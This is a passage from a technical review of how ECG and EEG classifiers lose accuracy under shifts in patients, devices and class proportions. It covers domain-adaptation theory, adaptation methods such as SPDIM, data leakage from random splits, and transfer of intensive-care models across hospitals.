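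Tent and T3A work on recordings as they arrive, so Lee and colleagues suggest them for continuous bedside monitoring. SHOT needs the complete set of target recordings first, which is feasible for overnight sleep studies. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, Tent and SHOT, which change the network by gradient steps, were more prone to severe losses in performance than T3A. Tent and T3A also keep their changes between batches, so the same ECG can get a different result depending on which patients came before it. This makes the model harder to audit than a fixed one.

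### Data requirements and intended shifts

Lalou and colleagues point out that the type of shift is often unknown in practice, which makes it hard to match a method to the shift. None of the nine methods in the table below is designed for label shift, and several become less reliable when it occurs.

| Method | Source data needed to adapt | Target data needed (all unlabelled) | Shift it is meant to correct |
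|---|---|---|---|
| MMD alignment | Labelled recordings | Recordings available during training | Covariate shift, if source and target share useful features |
| CORAL | Labelled recordings | Enough recordings to estimate covariances | Conditional shift that a linear transformation of the features can undo |
| DANN | Labelled recordings | Recordings available during training | Covariate shift, if source and target share useful features |
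| CDAN | Labelled recordings | Recordings available during training | Covariate and conditional shift, if predicted classes are mostly right |
| Riemannian re-centring | None, if the model was trained on re-centred matrices | Multichannel EEG from each patient or session | Conditional shift from linear mixing, with equal class proportions |
| AdaBN | None | Enough recordings to estimate means and standard deviations | Changes in the offset and scale of individual features |
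| Tent | None | Batches of recordings as they arrive | No single type; confident predictions must be mostly right |
| SHOT | None | The complete set of recordings before use | No single type; classes must stay separate and be fairly balanced |
| T3A | None | Recordings as they arrive | Conditional shift that moves the typical features of a class without mixing the classes |

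## Theory: when matching two distributions lowers the error and when it raises it

The usual justification for alignment is an upper bound on the target error, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). The bound contains a term that alignment does not control. Later work found that this term can grow as alignment improves, and must grow when class proportions differ between source and target.

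### The upper bound and the term nobody can measure

The bound applies to tasks with two classes. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that a given type of model can represent. For every classifier *h* in that set,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

where $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the error rates on source and target. The full theorem adds an allowance for finite samples, which shrinks as the number of recordings grows.

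The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ compares how often two classifiers from $\mathcal{H}$ disagree on source recordings with how often they disagree on target recordings. If they disagree on 5% of source recordings and 15% of target recordings, the difference is 10 percentage points. Half the divergence is the largest such difference over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so researchers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled recordings from both hospitals, and in practice they use the proxy A-distance.

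The best joint error λ is the lowest total error that a single classifier can have on source and target together:

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \bigl[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)\bigr]$$

The term λ is small if a single way of reading ECGs works at both hospitals, and large if the same tracing has different labels at each. If the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 4%, the target error is at most their sum, 19%.

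For the proof, let *h\** be the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is higher on the target than on the source by at most half the divergence, and on the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

In training with an alignment loss, the classification loss lowers the source error and the alignment loss lowers the divergence. Neither lowers the third term, λ, because it includes an error on target recordings, which have no labels. Ben-David and colleagues expected λ to be small when people would want to adapt a model. That is reasonable for a fixed set of features, but a neural network learns its features during training, and λ changes with them.

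Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with a single measurement. Source values are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. Target values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every value correctly, so λ is 0. Adding 1 to every source value and subtracting 1 from every target value spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, which reduces the divergence to zero. But source values are now positive above 0.5, while target values are positive below it. Any classifier that is right about a value in one set is wrong about it in the other, so λ rises to 1 and a network with no source error would get every target label wrong.

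Half of the values in each set are positive, so label shift did not cause the errors. Matching the two sets need not have caused them either, since replacing each target value *x* by 2 − *x* would have matched the sets equally well and made every label correct. The unlabelled data fit both alignments equally, so they can't be used to tell which one is correct.

A better algorithm would not solve this. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, construct two targets with the same signals and opposite labels, both compatible with the same source. Any classifier's errors on the two targets add up to 100%, so every algorithm has an error of at least 50% on at least one of them. Assuming covariate shift does not help, because the assumption holds automatically when, as in their construction, no signal occurs in both source and target. They prove that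 a small divergence and a small λ are both necessary for a guarantee. They also describe two tasks with identical training data where a popular remedy, giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target, cuts the target error from 100% to zero in one task and raises it from zero to 100% in the other.

These theorems describe worst cases, and hospitals do not choose ECG labels to make adaptation fail. The theorems therefore do not show how often adaptation fails in practice. They do mean that a hospital with no labelled recordings of its own has to assume that λ is small, without being able to check. With a hundred labelled recordings, it could roughly estimate the target error directly. If the model got ten wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error would run from about 5% to 18%.

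### Unequal class proportions

If alignment succeeds completely, source and target features have the same distribution. The classifier uses only the features, so it must label the same share of recordings positive in both places. In the cardiology ward, 20% of patients have atrial fibrillation, compared with 2% in the screening programme. A classifier that is always right on the ward labels 20% of recordings positive there. After perfect alignment it also labels 20% positive in the screening programme, so at least 18% of the people screened get a false alarm, whereas labelling everyone healthy would be wrong for only 2%.

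Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, state this as a theorem. With perfect alignment and no source error, the target error is at least the difference between the proportions of positives, $|\rho_S - \rho_T|$. If the classes are split 50/50 in the source and 90/10 in the target, that is 40%. The same count works when the source classifier makes mistakes, since each mistake can change the share of positive calls by only one recording:

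$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge |\rho_S - \rho_T|$$

At this limit, every improvement on the source costs an equal loss on the target.

Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\bigr)^2$$

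*Y* stands for the labels and *Z* for the features. The bound holds when the label distributions differ at least as much as the feature distributions do. Better alignment reduces the distance between the feature distributions, which raises the minimum error.

The square of the distance is the entropy of the average of the two distributions minus the average of their entropies, with logarithms to base 2. The average of 50/50 and 90/10 is 70/30, which has an entropy of 0.881. The two distributions have entropies of 1 and 0.469, which average 0.734. The difference is 0.147, so with perfect alignment the combined error is at least half of that, or 7.3%. If the features remain 0.2 apart, this lower bound falls to 1.7%, and once they are 0.38 apart it is zero.

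For perfect alignment, this bound is therefore much weaker than the simple count, which gives 40%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is not necessarily the tightest possible. In their example with a single measurement, it gives a minimum of zero when the true combined error is 100%, so a low value does not show that the error is low.

They also looked for the effect by training DANN on three collections of digit images. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept rising. The decline was stronger when they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from one of the source collections. These results match the theory's predictions, but they did not run the same tasks with equal class proportions, so part of the decline may have another cause.

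*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods of this kind "fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ". That is correct for exact alignment but too strong in practice, because training usually stops well short of exact alignment and the equipment may differ so much that even a flawed correction helps. The paper instead proposes matching the features within each class and letting the class proportions differ.

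Wu and colleagues relax the matching, requiring only that no feature value be more than 1 + β times as common in the target as in the source. If 50% of source recordings and 90% of target recordings are normal, normal recordings are 1.8 times as common in the target, so a β of 0.8 allows a perfect classifier. If the source and target are swapped, abnormal recordings are five times as common in the target, and β has to be 4. Choosing β therefore requires a rough idea of the target's class proportions, and a larger β weakens the guarantee whenever the source classifier makes errors. Even with the right β, the network may align the wrong classes with each other. Wu and colleagues believe this problem affects every published domain-adversarial method, and they do not solve it.

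### A worked example with heartbeats

Suppose a model classifies heartbeats by a single number. Normal beats centre on −1 and abnormal beats on +1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model calls every beat above 0 abnormal. The threshold is two standard deviations from each centre, so 2.3% of normal beats cause false alarms and the model misses 2.3% of abnormal beats.

In the source, half the beats are normal and the mean is 0. In the target, 90% are normal and the mean is

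$$0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 1 = -0.8$$

The equipment is the same and each class looks the same, so this is pure label shift and the model needs no correction. Matching the means still adds 0.8 to every target beat. Normal beats now centre on −0.2, only 0.4 standard deviations below the threshold, and 34.5% of them cause false alarms. Among 1,000 target beats, false alarms rise from about 20 to 310, while missed abnormal beats fall from about 2 to almost none. The share of alarms that are correct drops from 83% to 24%.

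Matching the standard deviations as well, as adaptive batch normalisation does, leaves the false alarms at 34.5%, because rescaling around 0 does not move any beat across the threshold. Matching the whole distribution raises them to at least 44%. Half of the source beats lie above 0, so half of the target beats would have to as well. Only 10% of the target beats are abnormal, so at least 40 of every 90 normal beats would cause false alarms.

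Now suppose the target hospital's device adds an offset *d* to every value. Without alignment, normal beats centre on −1 + *d*. Alignment removes both the offset and the genuine difference in class proportions, so normal beats centre on −0.2 whatever *d* is.

| Device offset *d* | False alarms without alignment | False alarms with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 34.5% |
| 0.4 | 11.5% | 34.5% |
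| 0.8 | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| 1.2 | 65.5% | 34.5% |
| 1.6 | 88.5% | 34.5% |

Alignment lowers false alarms and the overall error only when *d* is greater than 0.8, the displacement that the change in class proportions causes. Missed abnormal beats fall only when *d* is below 0.8. With one feature and a fixed threshold, matching the means has the same effect as moving the threshold, and a clinician who cared far more about missed beats than about false alarms might accept the move.

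Someone who knew that 90% of target beats were normal could match the target mean to −0.8 instead of 0, which would remove the device offset without doing harm. Even a rough estimate would help. With a guess of 80%, normal beats would centre on −0.8 and false alarms would be 5.5%. However, the share of normal beats cannot be determined from the mean alone. A target mean of −0.8 could come from a 90/10 split with no offset, which needs no correction, or from a 50/50 split with an offset of −0.8, for which matching the means is exactly right. The relative heights of the two peaks in the target data distinguish these cases if the classes are well separated, but the peaks merge if the classes overlap heavily.

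### SPDIM: the same problem in EEG

Riemannian re-centring of EEG covariance matrices also matches means. Li and colleagues, who developed *SPDIM*, worked out when it helps and when it does harm. With *Q* for the rotation that all patients share and $e^{P_j}$ for the stretching that differs between them, the mixing matrix of patient *j* is

$$A_j = Q\,e^{P_j}$$

The class of an epoch determines the logarithm of the source covariance *E*:

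$$\log E = B\,(\mathbf{1}_y - \pi_j) + \text{noise}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_y$ is a list with a 1 for the epoch's class and 0 for the others, $\pi_j$ lists the class proportions in patient *j*, and *B* converts these lists into matrices. Subtracting $\pi_j$ simplifies the proof by making the average of log *E* zero, so the Riemannian mean of the source covariances is the identity matrix. If each sleep stage had the same source covariance in every patient, re-centring would itself introduce approximately the same term.

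The rest follows in three steps:

1. The mean of the patient's recorded covariance matrices is $A_j A_j^{\top} = Q\,e^{2P_j}\,Q^{\top}$.
2. Re-centring multiplies each recorded matrix on both sides by the inverse square root of this mean, $Q\,e^{-P_j}\,Q^{\top}$. The stretching cancels and leaves $Q E Q^{\top}$.
3. The logarithm of the result is $Q\,\bigl[B\,(\mathbf{1}_y - \pi_j) + \text{noise}\bigr]\,Q^{\top}$.

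The patient's own stretching $P_j$ no longer appears, so only the class proportions $\pi_j$ can differ between patients. If these are the same for everyone, re-centred epochs are directly comparable. Otherwise, all of a patient's epochs are displaced by the same amount, which depends on $B\pi_j$. In the heartbeat example, $B$ would contain −1 and +1, and $B\pi$ would be 0 in the source and −0.8 in the target. Subtracting $B\pi$ gives the displacement of 0.8.

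The extra matrix that *SPDIM* fits for each patient counters this displacement. The correction is approximate because the order of matrix multiplication matters, and it is good only when log *E* is small. In the sleep-staging network, the extra matrix has 20 rows and columns, with 210 free numbers. A simpler version fits one number per patient, which controls how far to re-centre.

Li and colleagues simulated two-class problems with 500 observations per patient and balanced sources, then deleted part of one class in the target. Re-centring fully compensated for the mixing differences when the target was balanced, as the proof implies. *SPDIM* did better than re-centring in almost every unbalanced setting, but its average accuracy fell and its results varied more as the imbalance grew.

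They then used EEG recordings from 34 people who imagined movements, and a model inferred from the EEG which movement each person was imagining. These datasets are balanced, so Li and colleagues could compare the original target data with a version in which the rarest class had a fifth as many trials as the most common one. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average sensitivity across classes, in per cent.

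| | New person, balanced | New person, unbalanced | New session, balanced | New session, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 60.3 | 60.0 | 76.8 | 76.7 |
| Re-centring | 69.6 | 66.4 | 80.0 | 76.0 |
| *SPDIM* | – | 68.5 | – | 77.5 |

This is the same pattern as in the heartbeat example. Mixing differs a lot between people, so re-centring still adds 6.4 points when classes are unbalanced, compared with 9.3 when they are balanced. There is less to correct between two sessions with the same person, and re-centring goes from adding 3.2 points to losing 0.7 under label shift. *SPDIM* scores 0.8 points higher than no adaptation in new sessions, but the difference is not statistically significant.

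Sleep stages are naturally imbalanced, so experiments don't need to create an imbalance artificially. Li and colleagues combined four public datasets with 426 people and used patient-disjoint splits. During training they sampled the five stages equally often, so the class proportions in every natural night of sleep differ from those in the training data.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | Healthy sleepers (32) | Patients (394) |
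|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| Re-centring | 70.1 | 64.9 |
| *SPDIM*, one number per person | 71.4 | 66.8 |
| *SPDIM*, full matrix | 73.5 | 69.9 |
| Same loss, whole network adapted | 49.0 | 42.5 |

In Dreem, one of the datasets, re-centring raised the score of healthy sleepers by 3.0 points but lowered that of patients by 2.5. The difference is probably because disordered sleep has more unusual proportions of the sleep stages, though Li and colleagues did not test that explanation. Compared with no adaptation, the full *SPDIM* correction raised the score by 3.6 points in patients and 5.2 in healthy sleepers.

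As the bottom row of the table shows, applying the same loss to every parameter of the network lowered performance on patients by 24 points compared with leaving the model unchanged. The loss works only because *SPDIM* limits how much of the network it can change.

The choice of network mattered almost as much as adaptation. Without adaptation, AttnSleep, an existing sleep-staging network, scored 68.7% in patients. *SPDIM* scored 1.2 points higher, a difference that the paper's tables do not mark as significant.

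Balanced accuracy also hides a likely side effect of the loss, which is that the model predicts too much N1. Suppose the night is 43.4% N2 and 6.8% N1, as Nikkonen and colleagues found, and an otherwise perfect model labels a tenth of the N2 epochs as N1. Balanced accuracy drops by only 2 points, but N1 in the sleep report rises from 6.8% to 11.1% of the night. Li and colleagues do not report the predicted proportions, but they say that noise and outliers can cause the loss to correct in the wrong direction, which raises the average score but also the variability.

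*SPDIM* needs the whole recording before it can adapt. In *Rectifying Geometric Misalignment*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a version for continuous use, which updates the extra matrix after every trial using the 32 most recent trials. They tested it on imagined movements in 21 people, with the rarer class 10% to 40% as frequent as the more common one. Re-centring was less accurate than a different network that used no adaptation. The online correction was more accurate than that network at every class ratio, but less accurate than the offline *SPDIM*. It updated too slowly at low learning rates and became unstable at high ones.

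Contrary to the simple theory, the loss from re-centring was about the same at every level of imbalance. In the heartbeat example, false alarms would rise from 13% at a ratio of 0.4 to 36% at a ratio of 0.1. Chu and colleagues suggest that a mild imbalance already distorts the decision boundary, and that more bias need not reduce accuracy proportionally. For sleep, the short memory could be a bigger problem, because 32 epochs last only 16 minutes and a patient can easily spend all of them in one stage. A loss that rewards diverse predictions would then push the model towards predicting stages that did not occur.

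The proof for re-centring also depends on the shared rotation *Q*. *SPDAlign* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lets each person have a different rotation. After re-centring, its method pairs target epochs with source epochs while searching for the rotation that brings the two sets closest together. The standard pairing uses every epoch in both sets, so if a patient has more N2 than the source, some N2 epochs have to pair with other stages. For label shift, the paper suggests a pairing that does not have to use every epoch.

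An estimated rotation would still not fix the swapped electrodes from the earlier example, which make wakefulness and sleep trade places. If the patient spent equal time in each, the unlabelled target epochs already match the source perfectly, so no rotation can improve the match.

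## Controlled experiments: how much accuracy is lost on new patients and new equipment

The bounds describe what can go wrong on a new target, but not how much accuracy a typical model loses. Testing the model at another hospital measures the loss but doesn't identify its cause, because the patients, equipment and labels all change at once. Researchers have therefore tried to change one of these at a time, mostly by splitting existing datasets in different ways.

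### New patients in the MIT-BIH heartbeat database

The standard ECG test uses the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, in which most heartbeats are normal but the rare types matter most. A supraventricular beat comes early but spreads through the ventricles along the usual path, so its QRS complex looks almost normal. A ventricular beat starts in the ventricles, and a fusion beat blends a normal beat with a ventricular one.

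Many early studies divided the beats at random, so beats from the same patient ended up in both the training and the test set. To avoid this, de Chazal, O'Dwyer and Reilly (2004), in *Automatic classification of heartbeats using ECG morphology and heartbeat interval features*, divided the 44 recordings without pacemakers into two sets of 22, now known as DS1 and DS2, with about 50,000 beats in each. They chose a classifier from twelve candidates using DS1 and tested it on DS2. It detected 75.9% of the supraventricular beats in DS2, but only 38.5% of the beats it classified as supraventricular were correct.

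*DeepArrhythmia* (2026) compares the two divisions most directly, reporting results for the same convolutional network under both. The network detected 90.0% of supraventricular beats and 87.5% of fusion beats with a random split, but 9.7% and 0.5% with DS1 and DS2.

Mousavi, Afghah and Acharya (2018), in *Inter- and Intra-Patient ECG Heartbeat Classification For Arrhythmia Detection*, collected scores for three older methods under both divisions and added scores for their own method. All figures are percentages.

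| Method | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, DS1/DS2 | Supraventricular beats found, random split | Supraventricular beats found, DS1/DS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published 2005 | 98.7 | 76.3 | 86.4 | 27.0 |
| Published 2008 | 95.4 | 75.2 | 73.8 | 1.8 |
| Published 2010 | 96.5 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 3.2 |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 99.9 | 99.5 | 96.5 | 88.9 |

According to the beat counts in *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (2025), 89% of the beats in DS2 are normal. A program that labeled every beat normal would therefore have been more accurate than all three older methods.

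The drop probably occurs because each patient's beats resemble one another and differ from other patients' beats. A random split puts most of a patient's fusion beats in the training set, so the network can classify the rest by their similarity to those. The training set contains no beats from the DS2 patients, so there the network has to rely on features that fusion beats share across patients.

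Some of the drop may be due to a shortage of training examples. DS1 contains 944 supraventricular beats, a third of the total, whereas a random 80% of the database would contain about 2,200. A shortage doesn't explain the result for fusion beats, though. The network could train on the 415 in DS1, about half of all the fusion beats in the database, and it still found almost none of the 388 in DS2.

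The network that Mousavi and colleagues built lost very little accuracy on new patients. It takes several beats in a row as input, so it may detect that a beat is early relative to its neighbours, a sign that is shared across patients. The 2004 classifier also used the intervals between beats, and did far better on supraventricular beats than the three methods in the table. But timing can't fully explain these results, because the main system in *DeepArrhythmia* also measures these intervals and found only 32% of supraventricular beats in DS2, with an F1 score of 0.39 for the class. The F1 scores calculated from published sensitivity and precision are 0.51 for the 2004 classifier and 0.91 for Mousavi and colleagues, who left fusion beats out of their test on new patients. Their result is so far from the others that it needs to be repeated independently before anyone relies on it.

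*HAT‐ECG* also reports a modest drop, from 99.91% accuracy with a random split to 90.81% on unseen patients. The size of the drop is uncertain because 99.91% is higher than the sensitivity reported for each of the five beat types, which is impossible if the figures come from the same predictions.

DS1 and DS2 have one patient in common. *Transport What Shares the Conduction Pathway* (Kim, 2026) notes that the 44 recordings come from 43 people. Recordings 201 and 202 are from the same man, and each set contains one of them. This overlap is unlikely to affect the results much.

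*Not quite unreasonable effectiveness of machine learning algorithms* (2018) raises a more serious objection. It argues that putting different patients in the training and test sets still leaves the two sets similar, because patients within one database resemble each other. This is a good reason not to treat a DS2 score as a forecast of accuracy at another hospital.

### EEG models that recognise the person

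In the heartbeat database, most patients have beats of more than one type. But when the label is a diagnosis, every segment of a person's recording has the same label, so a model can label them all correctly just by recognising the person.

Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, tested how much this matters. They used resting EEG from 49 people with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease and 49 with memory complaints but no measurable impairment. They cut five minutes of each person's recording into two-second segments, about 150 per person. In a random ten-fold split, roughly 135 of each person's segments are in the training set and 15 in the test set. A network could then learn 98 individual EEG patterns and the diagnosis attached to each, and score close to 100% without learning anything about Alzheimer's disease, even if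 the diagnoses had been assigned at random.

The network scored 99.8% with the random split and 53.0% with a patient-disjoint split, where chance is 50%. The people with Alzheimer's disease were ten years older on average, so age-related differences in the EEG could have helped the network classify new people, but they did not help much.

*Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) makes a similar comparison in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and adults with Parkinson's disease, using a random forest (a large set of decision trees) instead of a neural network. Chance is 50% in every row below. The first two rows give accuracy, and the others give balanced accuracy.

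| Task | People | Random split (%) | Patient-disjoint split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 98 | 99.8 | 53.0 |
| Seizure or no seizure | 14 | 79.1 | 65.1 |
| ADHD | 121 | 95.6 | 61.0 |
| Parkinson's disease | 149 | 92.0 | 56.2 |

The seizure task, also from Brookshire and colleagues, has the smallest gap, at 14 points. Each patient contributed segments with and without a seizure, so the network could not infer the label from the patient's identity alone. The gap that remains has at least two possible sources. The network may have learned what a seizure looks like in each patient. It may also have benefited from seeing parts of the test seizures during training, because seizures lasted about a minute on average, or some forty segments each, and a random split puts segments of the same seizure in both the training and test sets. Aggul's windows overlapped by half, so the random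 split in that study put some stretches of signal in both sets.

Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, trained more than 100,000 models to compare four networks on three tasks: detecting Parkinson's disease, distinguishing Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia and good health, and telling apart four real or imagined hand movements. With random splits, three of the networks came close to 100% on both disease tasks. On unseen people, the smallest network had a median balanced accuracy of 85.4% for Parkinson's disease and 58.1% for the three-way dementia task, where chance is 33%. The gap was much smaller for hand movements, because each person had performed all four.

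EEG may still contain some information about disease that carries over to new people. The 85.4% accuracy for Parkinson's disease is well above chance, though another network scored only 53.3% on the same data. For ADHD, Aggul's best neural network reached 73.2% after combining all of each child's windows, and *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* reports 72.7% accuracy for a compact network on the same 121 children. *MedTS-TTT* (Chen, Gui and Luo, 2026) tested ten models on the same three-way dementia diagnosis with patient-disjoint splits, and the best reached 58.1% accuracy.

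The difference between the two columns measures how far the random split overstated the result, not how much accuracy a model loses on new patients. A network that recognised 98 people never learned to detect Alzheimer's disease, so it had no diagnostic accuracy to lose. Estimating the loss requires comparing a model trained on other patients with one trained on labelled data from the target, as Ragab and colleagues do in their benchmark.

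Overstated results are common. Brookshire and colleagues found that only 17 of 63 studies applying deep learning to EEG diagnosis clearly avoided putting the same person's data in both the training and test sets. *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy* found that 22% of the studies it reviewed did so. Practice looks better for 12-lead ECGs. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* finds that several major studies split their data by patient, though others do not report whether they did.

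Patient-disjoint scores can also be too high. Researchers usually stop training when performance on a held-out group stops improving, and some then report the score for that same group. When Del Pup and colleagues did this with one person held out at a time, one of the larger networks had a median score of 100% for Parkinson's disease and 90.6% for the dementia task. When they used different people for stopping and testing, scores fell and the smallest network performed best. In the disease tasks, changing only the person used for stopping could change the accuracy for a single test person by almost 100 percentage points.

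Scores from so few people are also imprecise, however many segments there are. Aggul had 15,014 windows from the children with and without ADHD, but the 95% confidence interval for the best network still ran from 66% to 80%. For heartbeats, *DeepArrhythmia* gives an interval of 0.583 to 0.603 for its macro-F1 on DS2, which is so narrow that it probably treats beats as independent. Kim resampled whole patients and got a much wider interval, 30% to 57%, for an unadapted model's average F1 over supraventricular and ventricular beats after training on DS1 and testing on DS2. A difference of a few points between two models on DS2 is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

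### New equipment

Changing the equipment while keeping the patients the same is harder, because most databases contain only one recording of each patient. One solution is to alter the recordings by computer. The patient and the label stay the same, so any change in the model's output must come from the alteration.

Wagh, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Latent Space Robustness and Uncertainty of EEG-ML Models*, used this design on large public collections of clinical EEG, with several feature extractors and two clinical tasks. They applied transformations meant to imitate realistic shifts and measured the effects on task performance, the model's internal features and the uncertainty of its predictions. The last two measurements don't require labels, so a hospital could in principle make them before putting a model into use. They conclude that these two measures "may help anticipate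 performance degradation".

Neither feature shift nor model confidence directly measures accuracy. Features can shift a lot without changing the predicted diagnosis, and a model can be completely confident and wrong. Lower confidence does sometimes flag degraded input. In *DeepArrhythmia*, added noise lowered the model's confidence, so more of the degraded ECG segments were sent on for further analysis. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) recommends combining the classifier's own uncertainty with a generative model, which learns what normal input looks like and can detect unfamiliar data.

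Adding simulated noise to recordings does not fully reproduce the change to a new hospital. A simulation includes only the changes its designers thought of, and it normally applies them regardless of the diagnosis. In a real hospital, interference and diagnosis can be linked. Very ill patients may be recorded at the bedside, near other equipment, while healthier ones are recorded in a quiet laboratory. A model could then learn to associate interference with illness, and an experiment that adds the same interference to every recording would not show what happens when that association no longer holds. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* reports that work on detecting shift in biosignals has been limited to synthetic shifts, which may not match real ones, and that no effective method has been established.

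Recording the same patient on two devices at once removes the need to guess what a new device does. The heart or brain is in the same state for both recordings, so the correct label is the same. If a model's predictions differ, the cause is the devices, their electrodes or where the electrodes sit. Two sets of electrodes can't occupy the same spot, so a careful study would also record with two copies of the same device to measure how much disagreement comes from position alone. The result would still apply only to the kind of patients who took part.

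The earlier studies of electrode position each lack part of this design. Kania and colleagues compared signal shapes rather than a model's outputs. Hamada and colleagues compared a model's outputs but did not record both positions at once.

Lee and colleagues tested EEG foundation models on recordings from electrodes in the ear, as an extreme case of a new device. They sensibly treat this test separately from tests on new patients and new datasets. But the ear recordings also differ from the pretraining data in their channels and in the people recorded, so a low score would not show how much of the lost accuracy was due to the device.

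### The same patient later

Whether the same person can appear in both the training and test sets depends on how clinicians will use the model. *A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (2026) makes this point about a ring that estimates blood pressure. If a device will be calibrated for its wearer, testing it on that wearer is legitimate. The test data should still come from a later date, because a random split within one long recording would hide any drift by placing training segments shortly before and after almost every test segment. The ring's developers did evaluate some of their models on new data from the same people.

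In the imagined-movement experiments of Li and colleagues, an unadapted model scored about 16 points lower on a new person than on a new session from someone whose earlier sessions it had trained on. This gap may not be due only to the person being new, because training on many other people differs in other ways from training on one person's earlier sessions. The comparison also doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost between sessions. That would require testing it on held-out data from the first session.

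Drift within a session is visible in the features. *Covariate shift estimation based adaptive ensemble learning for handling non-stationarity* plots one person's EEG features in two frequency bands, and their distribution moves between the training stage and the test stage. Such a shift reduces accuracy only if it moves some of the data across the decision boundary. The problem is clearer in long ECG recordings, where heart rate drifts over the day and a model that relies on the absolute time between beats can mistake ordinary fast beats for premature ones. Kim replaced those times with ratios to the patient's recent beats, which removes the effect of a gradual change in rate.

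Testing on a later recording from the same person holds anatomy roughly constant, but drugs, sleep, the course of the disease and drying electrodes can all change the signal in the hours between recordings.

### How far patient and device effects can be separated

Patient-disjoint splits within one database come closest to isolating the effect of a new patient. But if each person has only one recording, a new patient also means a new session and a new electrode placement. Aggul therefore says that a model can exploit structure specific to the person, the session or the device after a random split, without trying to separate the three.

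Tests across databases change even more things at once. *DeepArrhythmia* trained three kinds of model on each of four ECG databases and tested each model on all four. The scores below are micro-F1, essentially the share of beats that a model labels correctly. INCART is a 12-lead database from St Petersburg.

| Trained on → tested on | *DeepArrhythmia* system | Plain neural network |
|---|---|---|
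| MIT-BIH → MIT-BIH | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| MIT-BIH → INCART | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| INCART → INCART | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| INCART → MIT-BIH | 0.92 | 0.42 |

In these figures, going from MIT-BIH to INCART is the hard direction for one model and the easy direction for the other, so the loss depends on the model as well as on the databases. The plain network scored higher on INCART than on new patients from the database it trained on. The figures therefore do not support the paper's claim that the models share the same asymmetry between databases, or its conclusion that sampling rate, leads, device and class proportions cause the losses.

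Class proportions make such scores even harder to interpret. The third model, a support vector machine, scored exactly 0.6735 on VitalDB regardless of which of the other three databases it was trained on. It had defaulted to predicting the most common class, so the score mainly reflects the proportion of normal beats in VitalDB.

Some evidence suggests that differences between patients can matter more than a difference between devices. Kim adapted a classifier to each wearer of a chest patch and found that almost all of the gain was specific to the patient, with little due to an offset shared by all the patches. This result comes from one method on one device, and a correction that works for every wearer might exist in a form the method could not express. To separate the effects, researchers would need to record many patients on two devices and on more than one day. They could then use the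 same model to compare devices within a patient, days on the same device, and patients on the same device.

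## Cohort studies across hospitals and years

Retrospective cohort studies measure the combined effect of new patients, new equipment and new routines on a model's performance. Researchers train a model on records from one hospital or period and test it on records from another, where each patient's outcome is already known. Much of this work uses intensive-care records, because several hospitals have released theirs for research.

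### Intensive care across hospitals

*From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, an older comparison by Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, shows how large the losses can be. It covers 334,812 stays from four sources: one hospital each in Amsterdam, Switzerland and Boston, and the many American hospitals in eICU. The Boston records come from MIMIC-IV, a public database that most of the intensive-care studies below also use. Neural networks used data from the first 24 hours of a stay to predict death, and predicted every hour whether acute kidney injury or sepsis would begin within the next six hours.

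On new patients from the training source, AUROC was about 0.84 to 0.87 for death, 0.82 to 0.89 for kidney injury and 0.74 to 0.82 for sepsis. It generally fell at the other sources. The largest drop was 0.21, for a kidney-injury model moved from Amsterdam to eICU. Models transferred best between the two American sources.

A model's AUROC can hold steady at a new hospital even when the model does worse than one trained there. The sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU data and 0.769 in Boston, but a model trained in Boston reached 0.824 there. Sepsis was easier to predict in Boston, so the transferred model's score rose even though it was 0.055 below the local model's. Several of the studies below don't include a locally trained model for comparison, which makes their reports of little or no decline hard to interpret.

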